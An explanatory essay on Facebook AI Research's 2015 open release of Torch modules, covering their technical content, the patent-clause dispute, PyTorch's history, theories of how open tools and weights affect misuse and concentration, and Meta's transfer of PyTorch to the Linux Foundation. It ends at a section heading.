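# Facebook AI Research and the open release of AI tools such as Torch: effects on safety and access

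## Torch, FAIR and what an open release contains

Torch is an open-source software library for building and training neural networks, the type of program behind most modern artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in Switzerland, the United States and France wrote the version that Facebook later extended. On 16 January 2015, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the company's research lab, gave away a set of modules that made Torch faster. Members of the lab later led work on Torch's successor, PyTorch, which is now one of the field's standard tools.

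An open release can change who is able to build and study AI, and what harm people do with it or suffer from it. Arguments about both effects often conflate tools with trained models. The modules FAIR released in 2015 were tools, meaning code for training a network that has not yet learned anything. A trained model is the result of that training, and anyone who downloads one gets a working capability without having to train it. Evidence about releasing tools may therefore not apply to releasing models, or vice versa.

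### Torch before Facebook

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Finding that direction requires a derivative for each weight, and a large network has millions of weights. A framework is a software library that handles these calculations, so the user only has to describe the network.

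Collobert, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2011) built Torch7 around the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. They took the idea mainly from SN and Lush, two older toolboxes that Yann LeCun, FAIR's future director, had worked on. One command moves a tensor from the computer's main processor to a graphics chip (GPU), which performs many small calculations at once. Users wrote programs in Lua, a small scripting language. Collobert and colleagues chose it because it was the fastest interpreted language they could find and connects easily to C code. They acknowledged that Python had more libraries and more users.

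In Torch7, each building block of a network came with separate hand-written functions to compute its output, pass derivatives back to the previous layer, and compute derivatives for the block's own weights. The library chained these functions together, so users had to work out derivatives themselves only when they invented a new kind of block. An add-on later gave Torch general automatic differentiation, in which the software works out the derivatives of whatever code the user writes.

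Torch's code was free from early on. Torch5, the previous version, had a BSD licence, according to its home page, *What's Torch?*. This permissive licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the code. But Torch's GPU code relied on CUDA, the programming system of the chip maker NVIDIA, so people had to buy or rent NVIDIA chips to run Torch at full speed. According to *cltorch*, a paper on adapting Torch to other makers' chips, Torch, Caffe, TensorFlow and MXNet originally could not run on hardware without CUDA.

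### FAIR and the release of January 2015

LeCun, a professor at New York University (NYU), announced on 9 December 2013 that he would direct a new Facebook laboratory with the long-term goal of major advances in AI. He would keep his professorship part-time, according to the announcement quoted in Drobnis (2013), *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*. Facebook also announced a partnership with NYU. The news report *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013) gave the lab a more commercial purpose than LeCun had, namely to harness the social network's "massive trove of data". LeCun later told the NYU Center for Data Science that Facebook had originally called him and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, for advice on deep learning, and that he had at first refused to leave either NYU or New York.

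Thirteen months later the laboratory released its Torch modules. In the announcement Facebook argued that science advances faster when researchers share their tools and methods as well as their results. Soumith Chintala, a FAIR engineer who also maintained Torch, gave a more practical reason in TechCentral.ie's *Facebook open-sources new AI smarts* (2015). He said few AI tools were on the market, so Facebook was paying to build its own and releasing them for others to use and refine. He thought the modules could help start-ups and other companies that lacked the expertise to write such code. The two reasons are compatible, though the second implies that Facebook expected to benefit from other people's refinements.

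The article also called the library "Facebook's Torch", but Facebook did not create Torch. The error matters for judging the release because Facebook added to a library that, by Facebook's own account, Google and DeepMind, Twitter, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel already used.

The additions were these:

- a convolutional layer based on the fast Fourier transform, the main item;
- containers that spread training over several GPUs, by splitting either the batch of examples or the network itself;
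- a lookup table and a "hierarchical softmax", both of which speed up language models with very large vocabularies;
- a layer for speech and text that ran 3 to 10 times faster than Torch's own on a single GPU;
- a pooling layer for vision and text models, and a GPU version of a published method for compressing the updates that machines exchange in training.

FAIR based several of these tools on research that others had published. The Fourier layer began with a paper from NYU, and the hierarchical softmax built on work at Microsoft.

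### Why the gain grows with the size of the kernel

The Next Web's *Facebook open-sources its deep-learning AI tools* (2015), published on the day of the release, repeated the most striking number in the announcement, a 23.5-fold speed-up. That number is real, but it applies to only a small part of the problem.

A convolutional layer slides a small square grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. A kernel k pixels wide therefore needs k² multiplications for each output point, which is 9 for a 3×3 kernel and 169 for a 13×13 one. For each training example, the layer takes in f images, known as feature maps, and produces f′ new ones, with a separate kernel for each pair of input and output maps. For a training batch of S examples with maps n pixels wide, the direct method needs about S·f·f′·n²·k²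 multiplications.

The alternative uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. In that form convolution turns into point-by-point multiplication, so a program can transform the image and the kernel, multiply them, and transform the product back. For one image and one small kernel the transforms usually cost more than they save. Mathieu, Henaff and LeCun (2013), in *Fast Training of Convolutional Networks through FFTs*, noticed that a network layer escapes this problem because it pairs every input map with every output map. The program transforms each map and each kernel once and reuses the result in all the pairings. They put the cost at

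4·S·f·f′·n² + 2C·n²·log n·(S·f + S·f′ + f·f′)

operations, where C is a constant that depends on the transform algorithm. The first term covers the multiplications and the second the transforms. Kernel width appears nowhere, since the program pads every kernel with zeros to the size of the image before transforming it. Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft*, the technical paper behind FAIR's release, give the same formula without the constants.

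Dividing by S·f·f′·n² gives the number of operations for one pair of maps at one point: 4 + 2C·log n·(1/f + 1/f′ + 1/S). For a typical second layer, with 96 maps in, 256 out, a batch of 128 and images 32 pixels wide, the sum in brackets is 0.022. With C set at 5 for illustration and logarithms to base 2, the transforms add about 1 operation to the 4. The Fourier method computes all 32×32 points, but the useful output is only 30×30 for a 3×3 kernel and 20×20 for a 13×13 one. Per useful point, it therefore takes roughly 6 operations for the small kernel, compared with 9 for direct convolution, and 13 for the large kernel, compared with 169.

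Vasilache and colleagues compared the speed of the Fourier method with that of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library for neural networks, on 8,232 layer configurations using an NVIDIA GPU. The Fourier method generally did poorly with 3×3 kernels, because padding and moving data through memory often took more time than its 9-to-6 advantage in arithmetic saved. Its best result there was 1.84 times the speed of cuDNN. The best result rose to 5.33 times for 5×5 kernels and 23.5 times for 13×13, though the paper's abstract describes the 13×13 result as coming from a synthetic configuration.

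The speed-up was much smaller for whole networks. On AlexNet, an image-recognition network, one training pass through the convolutional layers took 284 milliseconds with FAIR's Fourier code and 469 with cuDNN, making FAIR's code 1.65 times as fast. The same pass took 307 milliseconds with cuda-convnet2, another freely available library. On a second network, OverFeat, FAIR's code was 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN and about 4% faster than cuda-convnet2. The release therefore gave outsiders a useful improvement on tools they could already get, but a large one only if they wanted unusually big kernels.

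The same paper's account of working with closed code is a better argument for open code than the speed record. FAIR's first version used cuFFT, NVIDIA's closed-source Fourier library. The library returned data in an order that required an extra rearranging step, and Vasilache and colleagues could not change it. They wrote and also published a replacement, fbfft, which returned the data in the order they needed, avoided extra copies in memory, and ran the convolutions they tested about 1.5 times as fast on average. Most users, unlike a well-funded laboratory, cannot afford to rewrite a closed component and have to use it as it is.

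### The patent clause

Facebook released the modules under a BSD licence and a second document, an "Additional Grant of Patent Rights". The BSD text covers copyright and does not mention patents. The additional grant gave users of fbcunn, the main package, a free licence to Facebook's patents on the software. This patent licence did not cover patents that a user's own modifications infringed, and it ended under certain conditions.

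Slatkin's *Facebook updated their open source patent clause* (2015) reproduces the original fbcunn wording beside its replacement. Under the original, users lost the patent licence automatically and without notice if they alleged that Facebook infringed any patent, "whether or not such claim is related to the Software", or that any Facebook patent was invalid.

Developers objected to both conditions. Slatkin (2015), in *Patent clauses*, relayed an argument circulating in January 2015 that a company sued by Facebook over patents would lose its rights under the grant if it countersued, and so could not defend itself in the usual way. It could not attack a weak Facebook patent either. The common Apache licence is narrower, since a user who sues over patents in a given program loses patent rights to that program only. Facebook had also moved React, its popular library for building web pages,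 to the same terms as Torch in October 2014.

Facebook revised the grant on 10 April 2015 "after something of a backlash", according to *React Patent Redline* (Mitchell, 2015), a lawyer's comparison of the two texts. Facebook's *Updating our open source patent grant* (2015) presented the change mainly as a clarification, but the revision also changed two terms that had drawn objections. The new text dropped the condition about challenging Facebook's patents, and it let a user file an unrelated counterclaim without losing the licence if Facebook had sued first.

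Lawyers who examined the revised version were not very worried about it. Luis Villa, in *React's license* (2016), argued that an explicit patent grant helps users, because under a BSD licence alone they depend on a court to infer one, and courts differ. Heather Meeker, in *Don't over-React to the Facebook patents license*, noted that a user who triggered the clause lost only the patent licence and kept the copyright licence to the code. She also thought it fair for a company to keep its patents usable against people who use its software and sue it. Villa disclosed that he had advised Facebook in the past, and Meeker that she represented it on open-source matters. Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Quartz, for *Outraged programmers forced a rare concession from Facebook on its open-source software*, that the reaction had been "a little bit overblown".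 These arguments do not justify the January 2015 wording, which had the two harsher terms.

The remaining complaint was that the revised clause still protected Facebook against lawsuits over anything at all but gave other contributors to the same code no such protection. In 2017 the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, barred code under these terms from its products, and Facebook then dropped the clause from React (IPWatchdog, *Facebook drops efficient infringement clause from its React software license*, 2017). Open code can thus carry conditions that favour the company behind it, and influential users can sometimes get them removed.

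### From Torch to PyTorch

By then Torch was falling out of use. Its fast numerical routines, written in C, were tangled up with Lua until contributors from inside and outside Facebook separated the two between late 2015 and mid-2016. Chintala (2023) recalls in *PyTorch's design origins* that FAIR's Torch team then had about three people. Adam Paszke, who had written to him looking for an internship, came to build the next version, PyTorch. The team copied the C routines from Torch and wrote a converter so that users could keep their saved models. It wrote the new design from scratch, modelling it mainly on torch-autograd, the add-on that had given Torch general automatic differentiation, and Chainer, a framework from the Japanese company Preferred Networks. Chainer later adopted some of PyTorch's ideas.

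The move from Torch to PyTorch changed the user's programming language from Lua to Python, which most new frameworks had adopted since 2014 because researchers already worked in it, as Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) explain in *PyTorch*. It also changed how derivatives are computed. PyTorch records each operation as the user's program runs, then works backwards through the record to compute the derivatives. A researcher can write a new kind of layer as ordinary Python code and need not supply derivatives by hand, provided the code uses PyTorch's operations. Many rival frameworks required the user to lay out the entire computation in advance, which made errors harder to find.

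"PyTorch: An Imperative Style, High-Performance Deep Learning Library" had contributors from Facebook, Google, NVIDIA, Twitter, Oxford, the University of Warsaw and other institutions. Facebook still employed much of the core team, and it kept PyTorch until 2022, when the company, by then renamed Meta, passed the project to the Linux Foundation.

### What a laboratory can release

AI releases called "open" differ widely in what they contain. Software is open source when its licence lets anyone read, use, change and pass on the code. An AI system includes more than code, and a laboratory can publish or withhold each part separately.

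| What the laboratory releases | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and try to rebuild it | Working code, and details the text leaves out |
| Framework | Build and train networks of their own design | Data, processing power, and the recipe for any particular model |
| Training code | Repeat or change the recipe for one model, on other data | The original data, and processing power |
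| Data | Check what a model learned from, or train another on it | The recipe, and processing power |
| Weights | Run the model privately and adapt it with further training | The means to rebuild it or trace where its behaviour came from |
| Hosted service | Send in requests and receive answers | Any view of the inside, and any guarantee that access will last |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code are public. Bioptimus, a French start-up, built a cancer-detection model on DINOv2, an image model from FAIR's Paris laboratory. Bioptimus's president, Jean-Philippe Vert, told the trade publication LeMagIT that the weights alone would not have been enough, because they let a user adjust a model only within limits. Bioptimus also took the training code and retrained the model on its own images. FAIR had described in a paper a further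 step that transfers what a large model has learned to a smaller one, but had not published the code, so Bioptimus had to develop its own version. Bioptimus released its model's weights but not its training data, which came from patients.

The 2015 release is near the top of the table. It contained a paper, additions to a framework and some example training scripts. The announcement lists no trained model or data. Users had to supply their own, along with compute, the processing power (mostly on specialised chips) needed to train and run a model.

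Facebook could grant access rights to a tool while keeping control rights over it. Access rights are the right to use and modify a technology now, and a BSD licence grants most of them. Control rights are the power to decide how a shared technology develops later, such as which changes go into the official version or which chips it supports. Anyone who builds on a tool that another party controls risks hold-up, in which that party exploits users once they have invested too much to leave. The dispute over the patent clause reflected a mild form of this fear. Concentration, in which a few organisations hold the means to build advanced AI or set its direction, can persist even when everyone may download the tools.

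Safety also covers two separate dangers. The first is misuse, when someone uses a released tool or model to do harm. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. FAIR's Fourier layer, a few per cent faster than a free alternative on ordinary networks, can have added very little. Researchers try to measure part of this risk as uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the tool. A laboratory that is unsure can choose a staged release, publishing in steps or to selected users first and watching the effects. It can stop between steps, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

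The second danger is to users, who run the framework's code on their own machines, usually without reading it, and trust the packages that come with it. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with that trusted software and reaches everyone who installs it. This can work with any popular framework, even one that has no dangerous capabilities of its own.

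## Theory: what open tools should do to misuse and to concentration

Two years after FAIR released its Torch modules, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether openness in AI is good for the world in the long run (*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, 2017). He knew of no earlier academic work on the question. He treated openness as several separate choices, since a laboratory can be open to different degrees about its source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

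He found some of these choices easy. Laboratories should share safety techniques, provided that doing so does not reveal too much else, and openness about goals builds trust between rivals. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also spur competitors on. He found the choices about code and science the hardest.

### Sharing code and the race to build advanced AI

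Bostrom argued that releasing code is useful in the short run because any number of people can use a program without using it up, so giving it away spreads existing methods at almost no cost. He expected a small gain, because so much AI code was already public. Over a longer period, companies that cannot charge for their ideas may spend less on research, mainly if a law or norm pushes every developer to share its work. When one laboratory publishes by choice, its rivals can still charge for their own work, and Bostrom thought such choices probably speed up progress. He was not certain, and cited an economic model in which free inventions crowd out so much commercial research that growth slows.

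His long-run argument concerns AI at or beyond human level. Such a system raises the control problem of how to make it do what its designers intend, and the political problem of how to ensure that the people who command it use it for the common good. Openness affects both problems because it makes developers more equal. If they all have the same algorithms and code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the leader.

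A close race makes the control problem harder. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test its controls. With a year's lead, it can wait and still be ahead. If its rivals are a few weeks behind, one that skips this work may overtake it, and the more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to skip it. The same pressure discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

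The political effects are mixed. A close race makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and preventing that was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But many independent powers find it harder to agree on restraint. If some future weapon is cheap to make and hard to stop, every additional holder adds to the danger. Judging only by the risk to humanity's survival, Bostrom tentatively concluded that the political effects of openness were negative too.

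Openness could favour either newcomers or those who are already powerful, depending on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, the wealthy gain influence because they can buy more of it. If ideas are scarce, openness helps small groups. Under complete secrecy, each group must make every discovery itself, so a group twice as large has more than twice the chance of winning. When discoveries are public, the group that makes the last one may win, so a small group's chance is roughly proportional to its size.

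Bostrom also gave two reasons to favour openness. First, developers can check a system's abilities against results, so they probably deceive themselves more easily about its safety. Outside scrutiny should therefore help safety work more than other work. Second, code released long before advanced AI arrives will have spread by then, so early openness adds little to the final race to build it. However, a laboratory that intends to close later cannot present its current openness as a promise to keep sharing.

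The argument about early release applies to Torch, which fell out of use within a few years of FAIR's release. A framework gives everyone the same code but leaves compute and data as unequal as before. By Bostrom's reasoning, it should therefore add competitors mainly in work that needs little compute or data.

Bostrom's reasoning also extends to model weights, although he did not include them in his list of kinds of openness. Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders the benefit of compute and data that someone else has paid for. They then have the same model as its developer until the developer trains the next one. A laboratory that kept publishing its best weights would therefore make the race closer than one that kept publishing frameworks. How much this matters depends on whether developers under pressure would give up safety work to stay ahead, as Bostrom argued but did not test.

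### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

People can misuse AI even before it is advanced. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, and withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker before telling the public. Critics also drew on computer security to argue for full release, saying that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

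Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, questioned whether lessons from computer security apply to AI. They argued that publication helps attackers only if the attackers would not have obtained the knowledge otherwise and are able to use it. The same conditions apply to defenders, who must also find a remedy and get it to everyone at risk. Whether publishing increases or reduces misuse depends on which side gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe did not count the other benefits of publishing, so a laboratory might reasonably publish even when the balance favours attackers.

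The people who gain most are skilled enough to use what a laboratory publishes but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The range differs for each part of a release. A scientific insight helps groups already close to the research frontier. Code helps less skilled groups, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

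Publishing an ordinary software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret gives little protection.

Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than software. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software update can remove. A company could try to detect fake voices automatically, but it might have to monitor calls, pay for a lot of computation and accept that some real voices would be flagged as fake.

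Attackers can also adapt to a detector. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, used a detector to filter out the articles it could catch. The articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. The large companies that would have to defend against such misuse, including Facebook, employ enough researchers to discover on their own much of what they would learn from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

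Their doubts apply much less to frameworks than to weights. A flaw in a framework's code is an ordinary software flaw, so the lessons of computer security carry over. An attacker who has a framework still needs data, compute and a recipe for the harmful model, and a defender can use the same framework to train a detector. Weights can supply nearly everything an attacker needs, and remedying their misuse may require changes in how people communicate.

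### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute made claims about what attackers could do without the release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that comparison into a procedure for large general-purpose models with widely available weights. The authors include researchers from Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as well as academics. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

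1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open models.
3. List existing defences, such as spam filters, laws and takedown services.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could strengthen the defences, including with the help of open models.
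6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the result.

Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases. In the first, attackers use a model to find security flaws in software automatically. Attackers and defenders already had free tools for this. The researchers reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. Their judgement, from February 2024, assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models will not shift the balance towards attackers, and either assumption could fail.

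The second case is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. This harm also predates open models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with earlier techniques. But users can train an open image model further to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the altered model, people with no expertise can use it. Some of these models run on a phone, where no company can block a request. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk here, supported by real incidents. They thought it infeasible to stop the general models from spreading, and favoured action against the altered models and the images.

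Six of seven earlier misuse studies were incomplete when checked against the six steps. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it cannot by itself show that open release increased it. Two years later, most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which calls for the strictest testing when an open model would exceed the best closed ones.

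The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also analysed marginal risks and benefits in its report on open-weight models (NTIA, 2024). It recommended that the government monitor these models without mandating restrictions for now.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the procedure for models, but it also works for a framework. For FAIR's Fourier layer, the second step would have identified the free library cuda-convnet2, and the analysis could almost have ended there. The comparison is harder for weights. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that renting the processors to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices. An attacker without that money could not replace the weights with the freely available PyTorch, but could replace them with comparable weights from another developer.

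The procedure does not settle whether to release, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it cannot assess dangers nobody has thought of.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 groups could build a certain harmful system without a release, and 1,050 could build it with the release. The release accounts for 50 groups. It would be wrong to blame it for all 1,050, or to call it harmless because 1,000 groups already had the ability. Those 50 are the groups in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

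Now suppose there is no substitute tool, and only 10 groups could build the system without the release. If 1,050 can build it afterwards, the release accounts for 1,040 of them. Its effect is about 21 times as large as in the previous case, although the tool and the final number of capable groups are the same.

The release may also help defenders. Let N₀ be the number of capable groups without the release and N₁ the number with it. Suppose defenders can stop no one without the release, but can use it to stop a fraction d of the capable groups. The net change in the number of groups that can succeed is

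N₁ × (1 − d) − N₀.

The release makes no difference overall when d = 1 − N₀/N₁.

| Invented case | Able without release (N₀) | Able with release (N₁) | Added by release | Share defenders must stop to cancel the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitute exists | 1,000 | 1,050 | 50 | 4.8% |
| No substitute exists | 10 | 1,050 | 1,040 | 99% |

If a close substitute for a tool already exists, releasing the tool reduces misuse even when it helps defenders only modestly. This is roughly the situation for a framework with several free rivals, and for weights that are no better than those already available. The first public weights with a new dangerous ability are closer to having no substitute, and releasing them would reduce misuse only if the defence were almost perfect.

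These figures count the groups able to build a harmful system, not the harm they would cause. Most of those groups may never try, while a single attack could be catastrophic. Percentages can mislead for a similar reason. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

For real models, the estimated effect of a release on misuse can depend on what the release is compared with. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The release therefore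 added little on this test relative to those models. It might have added much more relative to a world without AI models, but the test scores alone cannot show how much.

### Small increases that add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 1,000 capable groups at the start and each of ten successive releases raises the number by 5%. The first release adds 50 groups and the tenth adds 78. If each developer compares its model only with what was available the day before, all ten can report a small increase, and none will have reported the total increase of 629 groups.

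According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, total risk can become unacceptable even though each new model looks safe enough. This can happen when developers switch from comparing a new model with a world without modern AI to comparing it with the most dangerous models already available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a level of risk that society will tolerate, so that the total can be compared with something fixed. The baselines paper also found that developers do not consistently specify which comparison they use.

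Comparing a release with what competitors are expected to publish creates another difficulty. In the invented case where 10 groups are capable and no substitute exists, suppose two laboratories have equivalent models and each expects the other to publish. Each can then claim that its own release adds no capable groups, although together they add 1,040. Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated this problem and argued that researchers should not excuse a publication because someone else will soon publish the same thing, but should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

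Some companies already include such comparisons in their policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of thirteen organisations, which are their written policies on dangerous capabilities. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company relax its safeguards if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubted that a company could judge a rival's model and safeguards accurately enough. They also noted that total risk can rise even when two models are equally capable, because more people use them or someone combines the two.

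Defenders of marginal risk can reasonably point to the *International AI Safety Report*, which notes that a more resilient society with better defences could keep each increase in risk small even as models become more capable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a developer held to an old, fixed standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, though it acknowledges that a moving standard invites "risk creep".

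The objection defeats the practice of resetting the comparison with every release, but the subtraction still works, since anyone who keeps the starting point of 1,000 groups will see the 629. A developer can report both the effect of a particular release, measured from just before it, and the danger that has built up, measured from the original starting point.

The cumulative effect of frameworks is harder to attribute, because each improvement to PyTorch makes many kinds of model, including harmful ones, slightly easier to build, and no single update changes much. Over a decade, the total effect on misuse could be large, but so could the effect on defence and on harmless uses.

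### Why a company gives its tools away

The theories of misuse assume that the tools are released. Economic theory addresses why a profit-seeking company would pay engineers to write software and then let competitors have it.

One reason a company can benefit from giving away software is that it profits from something else that becomes more valuable when the software is free. Economists call such a product a complement. Bostrom's example is a software firm that gives away a program to sell support for it. Facebook did not sell Torch modules, so it lost no sales by releasing them, and any advance in image or language processing could improve the social network it made money from. A chip maker has a similar interest in free frameworks, because people who use them need chips.

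A company that allows publication can also hire people whom a secretive one cannot, because AI researchers like to publish to build their reputations. Bostrom thought this motive was strongest among the most capable young researchers.

A company also gets improvements it did not pay for. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, reviews earlier research on these incentives and quotes Meta's executives on the company's own. Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that PyTorch's wide use had been "very valuable for us", because outside research written in PyTorch was easier for Meta to adopt. When Meta released Llama 2, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that "Openness isn't altruism". Executives have reason to present any expensive decision to shareholders as profitable, but these statements fit the explanation Chintala gave for the 2015 release.

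The remaining motive is influence over standards. When many people use a company's tool, other companies have to make their products work with it, and a rival's paid alternative becomes harder to sell. A leaked Google memo, which Osborne also quotes, urged the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us".

These motives are stronger for frameworks than for weights. Outsiders can contribute a fix or a faster routine to the official version of a framework, and every user benefits. Improvements to a trained model are harder to contribute. Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers of open models generally do not see how people use them, and that users customise the models in so many directions that the improvements are hard to combine. Merging several altered models into one might eventually help. A company that sells access to its models also gives up revenue when it publishes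 the weights. Facebook did not face this cost with Torch.

### Whether free tools entrench the companies behind them

David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2023 that openness in AI may strengthen a company at everyone else's expense if it serves the company's interests. As Osborne describes their work and similar work by the political economist Nick Srnicek, large technology companies present open source as an alternative to their own concentrated power while using it to set standards, collect improvements from users and shape researchers' tools and habits. Building and running AI also takes chips, data, skilled staff and data centres, which free software does not redistribute.

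Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to PyTorch in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. They hold that the owner of such a platform can influence the direction of research by influencing which network designs, working methods and performance tests become the default. Osborne and Widder are co-authors, so the paper develops their position and does not independently confirm it.

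The argument contains a modest claim and a stronger one. The modest claim, that free tools leave the existing concentration of compute and data in place, has wide support. Kapoor and colleagues, who mostly favour open models, expect them to increase competition among applications but not among suppliers of chips and computing power, and cite Widder and his co-authors for this. *Beyond Release* (2025) makes the related point that many researchers may be unable to use a model that needs a great deal of compute, even when anyone may download its weights.

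The stronger claim, that free tools increase concentration, requires a comparison with what would have happened without them, as marginal risk does. Without Torch and PyTorch, researchers might have used another free framework, in which case Facebook gained influence that someone else would have had. Alternatively, each large company might have kept its tools private, which would probably have left outsiders worse off. PyTorch's popularity and the concentration of compute do not show which of these would have happened. The *International AI Safety Report* treats the effect of open weights on market concentration as an important gap in the evidence.

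A company that releases a framework gets its advantage mainly from control rights. A permissive licence limits that advantage because dissatisfied users can copy the code and develop it separately, though they would have to maintain their version and persuade others to switch. A company that releases model weights keeps an advantage as long as it can afford to train the next model and its users cannot. Users can adapt the weights they have downloaded, but they depend on the company for a successor.

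### Predictions on which the theories disagree

Bostrom and the critics of corporate openness agree that compute matters more once code is free, but they disagree about who has it. Bostrom described computing power in 2017 as fairly widely distributed, including across countries, whereas Kapoor and colleagues call the market for it highly concentrated. If Bostrom was right, the number of organisations training leading models should grow once frameworks are free. If the critics are right, research papers and small applications should spread widely, while leading models still come from the few organisations with the most compute.

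The marginal-risk approach to misuse predicts that people given a new open model will do little better at a harmful task than people with web search and existing tools, unless the model offers something those lack. Shevlane and Dafoe's theory adds that complete novices and leading experts should gain little, while people in between should gain most. An experiment that reports only an average across all participants could miss this difference.

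Clegg claimed that outside researchers make both released code and released weights safer, because they find problems sooner than a company's own staff would. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning implies that the two differ. Programmers could probably fix flaws in PyTorch quickly and send the fix to most users, but misuse of downloaded weights would probably continue after everyone knew about it, because the developer cannot change existing copies and the weakness it exploits may lie in ordinary social habits.

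If outsiders invest less in a company's framework because they fear hold-up, they should contribute more once the company gives up control. The change of legal owner should matter less if the company's influence comes mainly from its compute and staff.

The theories also differ on how long openness lasts. Bostrom suggested that early openness might become a norm or commitment that developers find difficult to abandon. The commercial account predicts that a company will keep giving away frameworks, which bring it improvements and recruits, but will stop publishing its best weights once it can earn more by selling access to them.

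## A natural experiment and a hardware test: who controls an open framework

Researchers can rarely test whether outside companies contribute more to a framework once its owner gives up control, because owners tend to widen access at the same time. For example, when Tesla opened its patents in 2014, it lost some control over its technology and also let rivals use it.

PyTorch is an exception because Meta transferred it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software, in September 2022. The code had a permissive BSD licence before and after the transfer, so outsiders' access rights stayed the same while control rights changed. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it changes one condition and leaves others alone. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) used the transfer to measure how outside companies respond when a framework's owner shares control.

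### What Meta gave up

Meta placed PyTorch under a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation. Representatives of AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, NVIDIA and Meta itself formed the first governing board, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research*. This gave the other companies a say in decisions about the project's direction that Meta could previously make alone, such as ending support for a particular chip.

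Meta kept a good deal of practical control. It promised to separate business decisions from technical ones, and said the transfer would change neither the code nor the way developers worked. Its own products ran on the newest PyTorch code, and it kept the master copy on its internal systems. Only Meta employees could therefore merge a proposed change into the official version, and Yue and Nagle report that this was still so in July 2024. The Linux Foundation also took technical control of PyTorch's main repository only, leaving out more than 70 related ones. (A repository is an online store for a project's code and its history.)

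The public announcement surprised most outsiders, but Meta and the Linux Foundation had been talking privately for more than two years. They agreed in principle in spring 2022 and recruited a few other companies around then, so Yue and Nagle treated April to September 2022 as a transition period, separate from the months before and after.

### Why chip makers had more to fear than users

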